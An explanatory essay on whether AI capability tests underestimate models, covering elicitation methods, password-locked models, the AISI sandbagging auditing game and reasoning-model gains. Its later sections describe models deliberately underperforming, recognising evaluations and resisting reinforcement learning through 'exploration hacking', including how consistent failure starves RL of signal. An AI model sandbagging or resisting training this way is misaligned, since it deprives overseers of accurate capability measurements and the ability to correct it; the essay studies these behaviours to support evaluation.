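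The methods failed more starkly on a set of political statements. The model was prompted to judge whether each statement was factually correct, yet every group of methods except one gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its factual correctness. The exception was combinations of many probes, built from the main directions of variation in the model's activity. These combinations did not solve a similar problem with online comments, where the prompts concerned sexual explicitness but most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely.

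Another challenge was imbalanced data. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will usually have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one. Random guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use these examples, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where other methods reached 0.75 with balanced data.

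The last challenge mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give firm scores to the mathematical claims and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on mathematics and X is an equal mixture of the scores on mathematics and politics. If the scores on both have the same distribution, the result is 50%. It is 100% if every political claim gets the average mathematics score. Some methods scored above 0.8 AUROC on the mathematics, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% relative confidence. Canavan and colleagues' shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), gives the example of a prompting method that ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

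These figures overstate the methods' performance in one respect. An unsupervised probe finds a direction but does not identify which end of it means "true", so the researchers chose the end that gave the higher score, which a user without correct answers could not do. In the command data, a method could also separate safe from malicious sequences partly by detecting a weaker model's style. The commands came from agents in an earlier experiment, and the weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but none of the malicious steps.

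The experiments support the claim that elicitation can fail without warning, since someone who lacked the right answers would see a confident set of labels and no sign of trouble. They offer much less support for the claim that it fails more often as models improve. The researchers compared models on only one task, where the easy-to-hard probe did better on the larger model. This doesn't show that the larger model had a smaller overhang, because its best achievable score may also have been higher. Both models date from 2024, and the researchers left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, including the algorithm that Wen and colleagues had proposed. A study of the trend would need to run the same challenges on a series of increasingly capable models and find the best achievable score for each.

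### An exercise in Ancient Greek

*My unsupervised elicitation challenge*, posted in April 2026 by someone who had been learning Ancient Greek for a week, describes a more natural example, a fill-in-the-blanks homework problem from a textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 got it wrong, but could correct itself when given fairly specific hints. The challenge was to get a perfect answer from the model without knowing any Greek. Entrants could give the model every Greek textbook in existence, but not the answers.

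*Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* later revealed that the errors were in the accents. Greek accents change with the surrounding words. For example, *Ἑλληνικός* means "Greek" and *λόγος* means "word". In *Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος*, "Greek word", the accent on the adjective's last vowel slopes the other way because another word follows. When Opus 4.6 filled in the blanks, it made some of these changes and missed others.

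The challenge attracted a little over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most entrants either told the model to check its work or had it generate many answers and pick the best. To the setter, these efforts seemed to do worse on average than giving the model the exercise with extended thinking switched on. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent about $100 on tokens, using software that directed several copies of the model and had them review the work. He ran it once with a high compute setting and once with a lower one, and both runs failed.

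There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 had most of the ability it needed, although these failures could mean that it did not. When the setter translated the passage into English and asked the model to translate it back, it got all the accents right but made a different small mistake, comparable to confusing "a" and "an". The hints are weaker evidence, because they told the model what to look for, and the setter had to know when to stop giving them. The strongest evidence comes from a LessWrong user who learned the correct answer after a failed attempt and then got Opus 4.6 to produce it, apparently without cheating. This user stressed how many tokens the model could use and described the grader as "arbitrarily adversarial".

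That run suggests that a permissible prompt existed all along, but knowing the answer may have helped the user choose a prompt or decide when to stop. After two hours of work, another participant also learned the answer, but in a further 15 minutes still couldn't design a scaffold that would generalise to similar problems.

Whether this counts as an elicitation overhang therefore depends on who is eliciting. People who knew Greek had already got the model to produce the right accents, so for them the ability was demonstrated. The model could probably have done the exercise for people who didn't know Greek, but none of the submissions that used it got it to do so. Opus 4.6 seems to have lacked the ability to notice, unprompted, that the accents needed checking. Giving it more attempts or more time for review helped little, because it didn't notice this during review either.

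What happened next counts against a growing overhang. Just over a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. The setter first tested it with adaptive thinking accidentally switched off and concluded that it failed too. With adaptive thinking on, it solved the exercise at the first attempt. One suggested explanation was that Opus 4.7 divides Greek text into tokens differently, but a reader who compared several phrases found almost no difference in the Greek itself. The setter's other guess was that the newer model is better at many things. On this exercise, greater general ability apparently made elicitation easier. But this is only one exercise, and anyone who knows Greek can mark it, so it can't show what would happen on a task that nobody can judge.

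### Gradual decline and when it starts

The Greek challenge and the experiments by Canavan and colleagues both support the premise that elicitation can fail without deception. Ordinary causes were enough to explain the failures, and nothing in either case suggests that a model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The 2025 commenter doubted whether testers could tell deceptive failures from ordinary ones, since even a deceptive model's results might look like a problem with the prompt. If so, a developer can't take the absence of obvious scheming as evidence that its elicitation worked.

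The premise that elicitation methods fail gradually rests on an analogy with other AI measurements, which mostly change smoothly when averaged over many tasks. Human grading makes the premise plausible, because graders' accuracy falls gradually from 95% towards 50% and the training signal weakens with it. Grading would also fail at different times in different subjects, so the average would change smoothly even if the failure in each subject were sudden.

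But even if the decline is gradual, the argument doesn't establish that it has started. Graders might remain almost perfectly accurate for several more generations of models and become noticeably less accurate only when most of the work is beyond them. Someone could accept that today's methods would eventually fail on a vastly superhuman model and still believe that the overhang is shrinking this year.

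It would also be hard to get evidence that elicitation had begun to fail. Researchers can test a method by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether the method recovers it. As Redwood notes, this works only for abilities someone has already observed, since the researchers need to know what full recovery looks like. If elicitation began to fail on abilities nobody had seen, these tests could keep giving good results.

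### Whether methods keep up

The overhang can grow even while elicitation improves. It can be measured as the difference between the longest task a model could complete under the best elicitation and the longest task testers get it to complete, or as the ratio of the first to the second. Suppose one model could complete a 10-hour task and testers elicit 80% of that length, while its successor could complete a 40-hour task and testers elicit 90%. The overhang has risen from 2 hours to 4, but as a ratio it has fallen from 1.25 to 1.11.

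A safety margin that multiplies test results depends on the ratio between measured and actual ability. For such a margin, the argument requires a strong version of its fourth premise, that testers bring out a smaller share of each new model's ability than they did of the last model's. It is not enough for their methods to be imperfect, or for models to improve faster than methods do.

One reason to doubt this argument is that stronger models can help with elicitation. They can write prompts, build scaffolds, propose strategies and grade answers, and Wen and colleagues' method relies on the model's own judgment of which labels fit together. Stronger models could be very effective at eliciting the capabilities of older ones. For the Greek exercise, Opus 4.7 could presumably tell Opus 4.6 to watch the accents, an instruction that no entrant without Greek knew to give.

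However, testers of the most capable model at any moment have no stronger model to help them. They can use other copies of the model, as Greenblatt did, but the copies may share the blind spot that caused the failure. It is therefore more plausible that elicitation methods fall behind on newly released models than on models a year or two old, so the argument is mainly a reason to worry about overhang at release.

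### A bound from tasks that models train on

The commenter who thought that the overhang had held steady or shrunk proposed a way to limit how far tests could underestimate a model. RL does a decent job of eliciting ability on the kinds of tasks developers train on, at least with an inference budget like the one used in training. Models may be under-elicited on messier work, but testers can measure performance on the trained tasks and conservatively assume that better elicitation would raise performance on messy tasks to the same level. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours on software tasks with automatic checks and 2 hours on messy office work. On this assumption, the 2-hour measurement underestimates the model's horizon on office work by at most a factor of eight.

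This method is attractive because it replaces an unknown maximum with something measurable, and in 2025 the commenter thought that it often gave a bound that wasn't very alarming. The bound has probably become less reassuring since then. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of the year AI systems would have a time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need little original thought. Suppose that a model reaches one working year, or about 2,000 hours, on such tasks and 16 hours on messy ones. The method would then allow for an underestimate of up to 125-fold. A developer could no longer use the bound to show that the overhang is small, although this doesn't mean that the overhang has grown.

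*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes models that can translate a large program into another programming language within a week but often produce very poor work when asked to do original research from start to finish. It gives the standard explanation that RL with automatic checks favours tasks where good and bad results are easy to tell apart. How much of the gap between the two kinds of task is overhang depends on whether training failed to bring out research ability the models have or never created that ability.

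Another explanation, from a LessWrong reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, is that AIs may do well on very long software tasks partly because these are easy to split up and delegate. For the longest tasks, the commenter thought this was the main reason. If so, success on them is weak evidence of how well AIs do on work that would be hard to hand to a huge team of people who each know little about the whole. The bound would still hold, but it would be far above what any elicitation could achieve.

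These possibilities are difficult to separate in real software work. METR (2025) gave AI agents from early that year 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily use as it stood, because of problems with formatting, test coverage or general quality. A better prompt or scaffold could probably fix the formatting, but poor quality might reflect a lack of judgement, which better elicitation would be less likely to fix. The study measured a gap between passing the tests and producing usable code, but only further elicitation on the same tasks could show how much of that gap is overhang.

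A similar disagreement arose in the 2025 thread over Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. One participant had seen far fewer blunders when using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and so attributed most of the models' blunders on the test to poor elicitation, but could not quantify the effect. Responding to a related claim, another participant said that models are generally worse at operating a computer than at programming, so a larger number of errors is not much evidence of under-elicitation.

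The commenter who had argued for a growing overhang accepted that such a rough bound may be useful, but thought it inadequate for high-quality assurance because it can't account for failures that nobody has thought of. The bound assumes that a model would never perform better on messy tasks than on the tasks developers trained it on. That seems reasonable for ordinary office work, but less so for abilities with no counterpart in training, such as recognising an author from a few anonymous posts. The person who proposed the bound had mentioned such narrow superhuman abilities as a possible source of overhang, but added that people hadn't really seen them yet.

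It is hard to know how much weight to give that absence, since nobody would have seen an ability that nobody has elicited. The weight also depends on what the bound is for. Alfour claimed that an overhang is likely, and as the commenter conceded, that takes more evidence than showing that one is too probable to dismiss. An unexamined way for elicitation to fail can be a serious gap in a safety case but give very little reason to think that the overhang is growing.

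## Models that hide or withhold what they can do

A model that holds back can have a large overhang even if its testers use excellent methods. Suppose an older model could solve at most 60% of a set of tasks, and its testers get it to solve 50%. Its successor could solve 80%, and the testers' improved methods would get it to solve 75% if it made a full effort, but it holds back and scores 50%. The overhang has grown from 10 points to 30, even though the methods improved and the test score stayed the same.

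Withholding adds to the overhang only if testers can't undo it. If a little training restored the successor's 75%, then for any tester able to train it, the overhang would be 5 points, less than the older model's. The effect on the trend therefore depends on how often models withhold and how much of the withheld ability testers recover. Researchers know far more about recovery than about how often models withhold, because they can study recovery in models they have trained to withhold.

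### Sandbagging, refusal and recognition of tests

A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, because it expects a high score to lead to retraining or restrictions. A dishonest developer could also train a model to sandbag. Refusal usually comes from safety training, and the tester can see it. A model that recognises it is being tested won't necessarily score lower, since it might try harder, act more cautiously or carry on as before.

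Refusal and sandbagging can overlap. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, gave leading models questions about dangerous biology and told them only that they were undergoing reinforcement learning. Most answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid disclosing something harmful. Such wrong answers look like ignorance, so a tester who only counts refusals will miss them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training a model not to refuse may remove explicit refusals but leave hidden underperformance.

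*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it requires comparing a model's performance with an ability that may be unknown. The paper's test gives a model the same harmless questions with and without a note claiming that they measure dangerous abilities. A lower score with the note would show that the model was holding back, but the difference would only be a minimum estimate of how much, because the model might hold back in both cases.

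Researchers who have hidden an ability themselves can measure how much of it they get back. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure success as

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% when unlocked and 50% after elicitation, the recovery is 30/40, or 75%.

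### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard way of hiding an ability in a model. The researchers fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code.

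Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually worked very well. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model learns less from a one-letter answer. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

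The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, raised them above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which involved fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the code explanations, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

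The researchers also tried RL, which doesn't need demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code explanations if the locked model already produced some good answers. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at the task. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, RL failed because it had no good answers to reinforce.

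### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, added models locked by circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal activity moves away from its original values. The study compared elicitation methods including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers. According to Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective. Tan and colleagues report that activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, largely failed on the circuit-broken models.

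In August 2026, Tan and colleagues had more success with a different way of changing internal activity. They tried to unlock three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without changing the weights, and tested them on school science questions. When they had locked a model by prompting, fine-tuning or RL, correcting its activity at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The same correction failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, whose lock changes the internal state across many layers. Replaying the internal activity that the password produces restored the full ability in these models too.

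These figures are probably better than a real tester could achieve. The researchers found the correction by comparing each model's internal activity when it was honest with its activity when it was locked, which they could do because they had built the locks. Someone testing an unfamiliar model would first have to find a situation in which it was honest.

### The AI Security Institute's auditing game

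Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested whether people could find withheld ability without knowing where it was. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that imitated an 8-billion-parameter model unless given a password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, while Oak did it only on cybersecurity challenges.

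The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and judged Cedar the only one fit to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly and caught Cedar. They ran out of time to train Oak on the cybersecurity test, but later analysis showed that training would have raised its score substantially.

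| Method | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Smaller gains than some honest models | Up 8 points on cybersecurity |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Above its score with the password | Up about 35 points on cybersecurity |
| Training on one correct answer from another test | Large gains on most tests | Almost no gain on cybersecurity |
| Training against refusals | No useful gain | No useful gain |

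The password raised Oak's cybersecurity score by only 13 points, so training on one example did more than undo the lock. Such training also raised one honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. These gains make the method unreliable for detecting sandbagging, but they are useful for measuring the overhang, where the aim is to get the higher score whatever the reason for the lower one. Testers still have to check that they haven't just taught the model the answer. In noughts and crosses, for example, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

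Adding noise to the weights was less effective. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that small random changes to a sandbagging model's weights frequently improved its performance. When Taylor and colleagues tried this on Cedar and Oak, the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where the models were withholding and 1.04 times on tasks where they performed normally. That difference is too small to reliably distinguish withholding from normal performance.

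### Resistance to reinforcement learning

A model might resist training, although neither Cedar nor Oak did. RL can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. In the algorithm Jang and colleagues used, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

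RL reinforces successful attempts, so it brings out little from a model that avoids good answers consistently enough, whatever its real ability. Researchers call this exploration hacking. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57). If it succeeds only 0.1% of the time, the chance falls below 1%.

Jang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. On a benchmark for writing efficient code for AI chips, a version prompted to do badly recovered its normal performance within 100 steps of RL, while a version trained to do badly was still well below that level after more than 500 steps.

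In another experiment, the model passed about 65% of programming tests normally but only about 20% when the task contained a sign that it was a safety evaluation. RL raised the low score two- to threefold when the model had been trained lightly to underperform, but hardly at all when it had been trained more heavily. On biology questions, RL improved the model's answers when the sign was absent but made them worse when it was present, even though it rewarded correct answers in both cases.

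Fine-tuning on correct answers worked where RL had failed. On the biology questions, ten training steps raised accuracy in the supposed evaluation from 80% to 98%. On programming, even the heavily trained model recovered in about 100 steps. The correct programming answers came from a smaller model, although the researchers selected the best ones.

Resisting RL was also harder on tasks that gave partial credit, because some attempts scored higher than others and RL could reinforce them. All the experiments used one family of models and one RL algorithm, so a stronger training procedure might recover more of the hidden capability.

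These results suggest that withholding is most dangerous on tasks where answers are hard to check. For many programming problems, testers can write or buy a correct answer and use it for fine-tuning. For original research, they may have no correct answer to train on and no reliable way to score attempts for RL. They could train the model on easier tasks and hope that it stops withholding on the harder ones too, but this failed on Oak.

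### Whether artificial locks resemble real withholding

One objection to all these experiments is that researchers created the withholding themselves. A password-locked model may follow a simple rule that a little training erases, while a model that came to withhold by itself might do so for complicated reasons and adapt when testers try to stop it. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their models' hidden abilities may be unusually easy to elicit, because the researchers had just trained the models to display them whenever the password appeared.

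They tested part of this objection on a toy problem, using models with 18 million parameters. Models locked throughout training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning. They still needed only a small number, but larger models might behave differently. A contributor to *Hypotheses for what is going on*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, cautions that the surprising result that a few weak examples can unlock an ability comes only from very weak models.

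Whether training restores a model's performance can also depend on how researchers made it underperform. In *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, researchers prompted OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to do badly on olympiad mathematics, then trained it on other tasks to restore its performance. Some methods worked, but only because they made the model worse at following instructions, including the instruction to do badly. These methods would probably not help with a model that underperformed for its own reasons.

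However, the artificial cases might also be harder than the real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that had to decide when and how to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it.

The best defence of the experiments is that they still test the methods. If prompting can't recover a known ability from Cedar, low scores under prompting are weak evidence that any model lacks an ability. Such failures are better evidence about real cases than successes are. Fine-tuning can remove planted locks, so it can undo some kinds of withholding, but a developer would still need a reason to think that any withholding by its own model would be of those kinds.

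### Whether more capable models withhold more

Jang and colleagues also tested leading models that nobody had trained to resist. Models told only that they were in RL training rarely underperformed to avoid its effects. When the instructions also gave them a motive and a plan for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

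In another version, 12 models learned about their supposed training from files they found while working. A judge model classified 23.3% of the runs with the most information as resistance to training, and 17.9% of those with the least. The researchers conclude that current models don't resist spontaneously and that many reason about their training without acting on it. The 17.9% is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, although even in those runs the models had read that they were in training. The study also predates this year's strongest models.

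There is little other evidence of unprompted withholding. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* reports one unmodified model that underperformed without being explicitly told to. But AISI found that noise sometimes raises the scores of models that are performing normally, so a higher score with noise doesn't prove that the model was holding back on purpose.

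A model must be able to recognise tests to sandbag only on them, so this ability may be a warning sign. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the ability in 15 open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Probes of internal activity distinguished test-like prompts from ordinary ones more clearly in larger models. However, the study left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which didn't follow this pattern, and included only one or two sizes from each family except Google's Gemma.

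Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared more sizes within each family and did not find a smooth rise; in some families the signal was weaker in larger models. The signal also moved from late layers in small Qwen and Gemma models to early layers in large ones. The evidence on size is mixed, and neither study tracks recognition by release date. Jang and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's abilities and safety tests, as evidence that frontier models can detect evaluations. But the card covers only one model, so it can't establish a trend, and a model that detects a test doesn't necessarily underperform on it.

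More capable models seem to be better at withholding their abilities on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to hit chosen scores on a general-knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions lowered their scores more readily. Because the models were following instructions, the result is evidence about what they could do if they had a reason to withhold, but it doesn't show whether they have one.

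Recognising a test may also affect some tasks more than others. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found more deliberate underperformance when prompts were designed to make models more aware of being tested. Programming was mostly unaffected, because the models' outputs stated an intention to do badly but still contained correct code. Oak and the models that Jang and colleagues trained show that withholding on technical tasks is possible. Without such training, though, withholding may distort software-based time horizons less than tests of biological knowledge.

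## The argument that the easy gains are found first

If models rarely hold back, there is a simple reason to expect the overhang to shrink. People who want more from a model try the easiest methods first, and developers then train the next model so that it no longer needs them. The reasoning goes:

1. Elicitation gains come from a limited stock of methods.
2. People find the cheapest and largest gains first.
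3. Developers build those gains into post-training.
4. Each new model therefore arrives with less left to find.

The conclusion is about successive models at release, so it also depends on how much hidden ability each new model brings with it.

### How a prompt became trained behaviour

Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest case of developers building a gain into post-training. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, illustrates the original technique with the problem of how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt contains this question, its answer, 11, and then a new question. A chain-of-thought prompt adds the working before the answer: Roger started with five balls, two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven. The model continues the pattern and writes out its working for the new question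 too.

Users later found that they could often leave out the example and just add "Let's think step by step". The phrase stopped reliably helping once developers had trained models to follow instructions. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) tried it on GPT-4, which only sometimes reasoned before answering. When a firmer prompt made it give reasons first, its answers matched people's less well than they had with no such prompt. Post-training may already have given the model the benefit, or written reasoning may not help much with social judgement.

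OpenAI went further in 2024 with o1, the first reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning to improve how it reasoned. If an older model scored 40% with a plain prompt and 60% with a chain-of-thought prompt, and its successor scores 60% with a plain prompt, the developer's training now provides the gain that users used to get from prompting, and the measured gap has disappeared.

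Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts the same for scaffolds that run several copies of a model at once. Anthropic's research tool, for example, relied on long prompts that gave each copy a fixed role and set how many copies to start. Epoch AI expects developers to train models to make these decisions themselves, because a model that has seen the task can divide it better than a developer writing a prompt in advance.

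The history of chain of thought also shows a weakness in the argument. RL made the old prompt unnecessary, but it also rewarded whatever reasoning led to correct answers, including habits that no one had prompted for. The trained version therefore went well beyond the technique users had discovered.

### Early gains, measured in training compute

To judge whether the largest gains come first, researchers need a way to compare methods that people tested on different tasks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed one. They reviewed published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For each method they asked how much extra training compute would have improved the model by the same amount:

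compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the training compute of a model that uses the method, and C′ is the training compute a model without the method would need to perform equally well. The definition assumes that developers train both models as efficiently as possible.

One of their cases comes from a 2021 experiment on school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier, a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge solutions, picked the one it rated highest. Together they scored higher than a model with 175 billion parameters that had no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Training the verifier used only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but writing and rating 100 solutions took about 200 times as much compute per answer.

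Most methods in the review had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their methods do best. Their figures for chain-of-thought prompting show how much such estimates can depend on the models and tasks tested. Results from Google's PaLM models gave a gain of about 9 on several tests. A second estimate, from models that had probably had more suitable training, gave between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra training compute look less useful than it is and so inflated the estimated gain from the prompt. The second set of tasks was also less mathematical.

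On the eighth dataset, the prompt raised the larger model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but the formula gave 0.05, which would mean the prompt had wasted 95% of the training. The formula failed because, without the prompt, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so accuracy couldn't be sensibly converted into compute.

Compute-equivalent gain is also a poor guide to the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the measure to training methods, points out that some improvements are worth more at larger scale, so their gains can appear to grow over time. Suppose a scaffold is worth twice the training compute on a small model and eight times on a large one. When developers move from the small model to the large one, the gain will rise fourfold even if the scaffold stays the same.

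Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when people combine methods for the same task. If the gains from five methods worth a factor of ten each multiplied, together they would be worth 100,000 times the training compute, which is hard to believe. Few papers had reported results for methods both separately and together, and the available results conflicted. When Google fine-tuned PaLM on scientific text and then also took the most common of its answers to each question, the estimated gain rose only from a factor of 5 to a factor of 6 on one mathematics test, but from 1,700 to 1.2 million on a harder one. The last figure probably reflects the limits of the estimation method.

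The results for AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, are easier to interpret because they come from one model. Its developers added six techniques one at a time. The model solved 6.7% of problems before the additions, then 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2% after each successive one. The fourth technique helped most, after the first three had together added almost nothing. The developers may not have invented the techniques in that order, but someone who had stopped after the third would have concluded that little improvement was left.

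Davidson and colleagues thought that whether the stock of gains is limited depends on the kind of method. They thought voting among answers and picking the best of several might be "one time gains", since there may not be a much better way to choose. They saw more room to improve tools, training data and scaffolds. Even verifiers had improved. A later version that learned from human judgements of each step, instead of only the final answer, added a gain equivalent to about another eightfold increase in training compute.

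### METR's attempt to improve on OpenAI's post-training

METR's March 2024 study comes closer to testing the argument because it measured two rounds of improvement to the same base model. METR assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, server repairs, hard science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution needed, and performance had levelled off by that point.

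METR measured OpenAI's contribution by testing different versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code. The base model completed 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in March 2023 did better, and the June update reached 30%. METR puts the total increase at 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

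METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold. Its staff switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, and added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the most elaborate version, the agent proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. These changes raised the success rate by 8 points, to 38%. The increase was not statistically significant, since each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points.

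OpenAI's post-training produced a larger gain than METR's later work, whether measured by failures removed or in log-odds. The post-training removed about 26% of the failures, and METR's work removed about 11% of those that remained. In log-odds, the gains were 2.1 and 0.36. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as one, although METR expected substantial headroom to remain.

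METR listed reasons why the results might overstate the possible gains. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and a better prompt would have reduced the 26 points. They had also chosen some groups of tasks because an agent using a related model had succeeded on at least a few of them, which tends to exaggerate the differences between agents of similar ability. Other factors probably made the results understate the possible gains. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered a limited form of training, and its agents did not use some obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations. Dangerous tasks might also have more easy gains left if OpenAI had done less to optimise for them.

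The result fits the argument that the easy gains come first, but it could more simply reflect OpenAI's far greater resources and its ability to train the whole model. METR had a small team that mostly made changes around the model rather than to it. A company with OpenAI's resources might have found another 26 points. The study also mainly covered a single base model, so it can't show that a later model would have less left to find.

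### Reinforcement learning as elicitation on a large scale

One commenter guessed in 2025 that the overhang had held steady or fallen since GPT-4, and credited RL, which developers had greatly expanded in the meantime. RL can bring out hidden ability because it searches on a scale people can't match. Suppose a model has a good strategy for finding software bugs but uses it in only one attempt out of 200. A user who watches ten attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing it. In an RL run with 10,000 attempts, the model will use it about 50 times. If those attempts score well, training makes the strategy more common without an engineer having to notice it or describe it in a prompt. Developers can repeat the process for every model and every task that a computer can score.

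The commenter limited the claim to tasks like those in RL training and to similar inference budgets. Someone willing to pay as much as a human worker's wages, or much more, might get abilities 6 to 12 months early. The commenter thought that GPT-5's highest reasoning setting was already fairly expensive and probably not a terrible use of compute, so it left little room for improvement. Another participant objected that a sensible use of compute can still be far from the best one.

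Another participant in the thread used METR's experience to distinguish gains from scaffolds from gains from training. METR had worked hard on its agents, which beat many commercial scaffolds on METR's own tests, but this work gained it less than waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training would have. The participant inferred that even the best scaffold available three years later would probably not have produced drastically different results. The participant was more worried about abilities that better post-training could bring out, because reasoning models had shown that such an overhang existed and it was unclear how much of it remained.

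### The overhang that reasoning models revealed

Epoch AI estimated the size of that improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. It fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, used it to estimate how much compute a model would need to match o1, and divided that by the amount used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The gain was about 9-fold on a set of difficult science questions. Across other tests and pairs of models, most estimates were between 1 and 100, with a central figure of about 10. The reasoning training itself probably increased total training compute by less than 20%.

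Epoch AI separated the effect of reasoning training from that of extra thinking time by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let users turn extended thinking off. It found that the two contributed about equally. In a tenfold gain, each would account for a factor of about 3.2, since the factors multiply. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed, and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain.

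Researchers disagree about how much of this ability GPT-4o already had, and so about how much of the gain was elicitation overhang. But anyone who had concluded from scaffolds like METR's in early 2024 that little more could be got from existing models would have badly underestimated what followed. Few had measured this potential because nobody outside the large developers could run the training. The premise that only a limited stock of gains exists is therefore much safer for prompts than for elicitation as a whole.

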